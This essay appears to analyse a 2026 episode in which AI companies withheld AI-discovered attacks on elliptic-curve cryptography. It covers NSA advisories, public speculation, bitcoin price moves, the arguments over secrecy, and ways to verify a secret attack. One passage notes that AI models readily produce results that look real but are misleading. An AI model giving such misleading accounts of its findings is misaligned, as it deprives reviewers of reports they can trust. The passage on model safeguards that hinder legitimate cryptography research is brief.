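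Other people also made guesses. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company had received a briefing, and he told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*). Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256 was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought everyone was reading too much into the advisories; he considered them a strategic priority, not an emergency.

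The guesses became more precise within days. On 5 December, the mathematician John D. Cook's *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) considered how strong a 256-bit curve would be if the rumors were true. The governments can't easily correct such guesses, because if they deny the wrong ones, people will notice the one they don't deny.

Withholding the findings also let readers infer that this attack was closer to being practical than the ones Anthropic had already published. Those attacks, on HAWK, reduced AES and lattices, did not threaten any system in use. To avoid sending this signal, a company would have to withhold some harmless results as well, which would deprive cryptographers of useful work.

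### Bitcoin and the cost of guessing

Investors also had to guess. People spending bitcoin prove they own it with a signature based on an elliptic curve, so a practical attack on that curve could let a thief spend other people's coins. Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince*, an article on the NSA's guidance, that bitcoin was at a two-year low by 3 December. Caputo and colleagues reported that other cryptocurrencies had also plunged, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

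After the companies' statement on 5 December, bitcoin rose about 3%, from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief, a small outlet. The relief probably didn't last because the companies had ruled out an immediate threat without saying whether bitcoin's mathematics was affected.

Prices can fall for many reasons, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from the warnings. But this kind of uncertainty costs people money even if the attack never becomes practical. It also lets anyone who has been briefed trade on what they learned, which is one more reason to keep a period of partial secrecy short.

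### The case against the silence

The privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian set out the main objections on 4 December. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), he complained that NIST, which is responsible for civilian cryptography standards, had issued one short statement and hadn't linked to it from its home page. The most useful technical information had come from the NSA, which many cryptographers regard as hostile. Everybody else had to rely on "breadcrumbs" that might be wrong.

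Soghoian's main worry was that the panic would lead organisations to change their encryption in a rush. He feared an upgrade like the one before the year 2000, when organisations repaired software that stored dates with two-digit years, but without the years of planning and testing. A rushed change costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline while it is under way.

The experts who could have calmed people down were mostly quiet. Soghoian believed that those who knew the details had promised to keep them secret, and would risk losing access to the most important event in their field during their careers if they spoke. He didn't name anyone or produce an agreement, so this is hard to check. But it is plausible, and it would create the same problem as the NDAs for biology jailbreaks, which is that the people best able to correct a mistake can't speak.

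He also asked whether the NSA had known about the weaknesses for years. If so, he argued, the agency could have spared everyone a hurried migration by speaking up earlier. He doubted that the government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers attacks on mathematics. The blogger Andy Wang went further in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (2026), suggesting that the NSA was speaking now only because language models could also find the weakness. His main evidence is that the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015, but there are innocent explanations for that. Only people with access to classified records can say whether the NSA already knew. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, but the NSA would hardly tell a journalist's source, or perhaps even an ally, about a secret method of breaking codes.

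Soghoian is right that the messages were badly coordinated. The agencies could have said on 2 December that the warning didn't concern the lattice papers, as the companies did three days later, without helping attackers. NIST could have said which stopgaps it recommends for ordinary businesses, instead of leaving them to interpret an advisory for military networks. His point about rushing is more complicated, because the algorithm's name is the detail that would most help organisations set priorities, but officially releasing it might well have caused a bigger rush.

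### The case for it

The best argument for the silence is that the algorithm's name alone could be what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. The name would show specialists where to look, and in 2026 they can also set a powerful AI model to work on the problem. The resulting damage could continue for years, whereas damage from a software bug ends when users install the patch. Some of the harm from decrypting recorded traffic would be permanent.

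The companies have also tried to make the search harder. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards can also hinder legitimate research, because an academic who wants to test whether P-256 is safe asks a model much the same questions as a spy does. The same problem blocked Hugging Face's staff when they tried to analyse the attack on their own company.

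How long withholding the weaknesses helps depends on how soon somebody else finds them. The companies themselves pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones. In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was about eight months behind. That was a general comparison and may be a poor guide to mathematics, but if a similar gap applied here, a Chinese laboratory could find the weaknesses during 2027. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI would have moved their own systems, or nearly finished doing so, but most of the organisations working towards 2030 would not.

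The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, for the view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good reason to let AI companies test their models on cryptography, since adversaries could still find a weakness that friendly researchers never looked for. The argument is harder for a company to use when it is withholding its results. If adversaries will probably find the weakness anyway, secrecy delays them for a while, but during that time outside cryptographers can't work out which related systems share the problem or how much worse the attack could get.

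Warning people without giving the method was probably right, because anyone can act on the advice to switch and very few defenders need the attack itself. Withholding the algorithm's name is harder to judge. It was defensible on 2 December, but it protected less after a few days of public inference, because a capable attacker can read Valsorda's blog too. Official confirmation would still help that attacker avoid the wrong target, but it would also help the administrator of a small network who has never heard of Valsorda and has to decide which system to upgrade first.

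### Checking a finding without publishing it

Outsiders cannot judge the withheld findings for themselves, whereas anyone with the right training can read the lattice papers. Whether reviewers could check a secret attack depends partly on the kind of attack. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that a full attack such as the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. That attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. A mathematical speed-up is much harder to verify if the improved attack is still too slow to run. A computer-checked proof helps, but only if it proves the right statement, and AI models are very good at producing results that look real but are misleading.

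A reviewer can sometimes verify an attack without seeing the method. She can generate a key, give the company only the public half, and ask it to recover the private half. If the company succeeds, she knows that the attack works. If the attack takes too much computation to run on a full-size key, she can have the company attack a series of smaller keys and measure how quickly the computation grows. She would still have to know which algorithm she was testing, so the test has to be confidential.

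The companies could also publish a hash of each cryptography paper now, as Anthropic does with its private bug reports. Their joint statement included no hash, publication date or mention of an outside reviewer. CIRG advises on this kind of disclosure, and some of its members had already kept Anthropic's lattice results confidential for two weeks.
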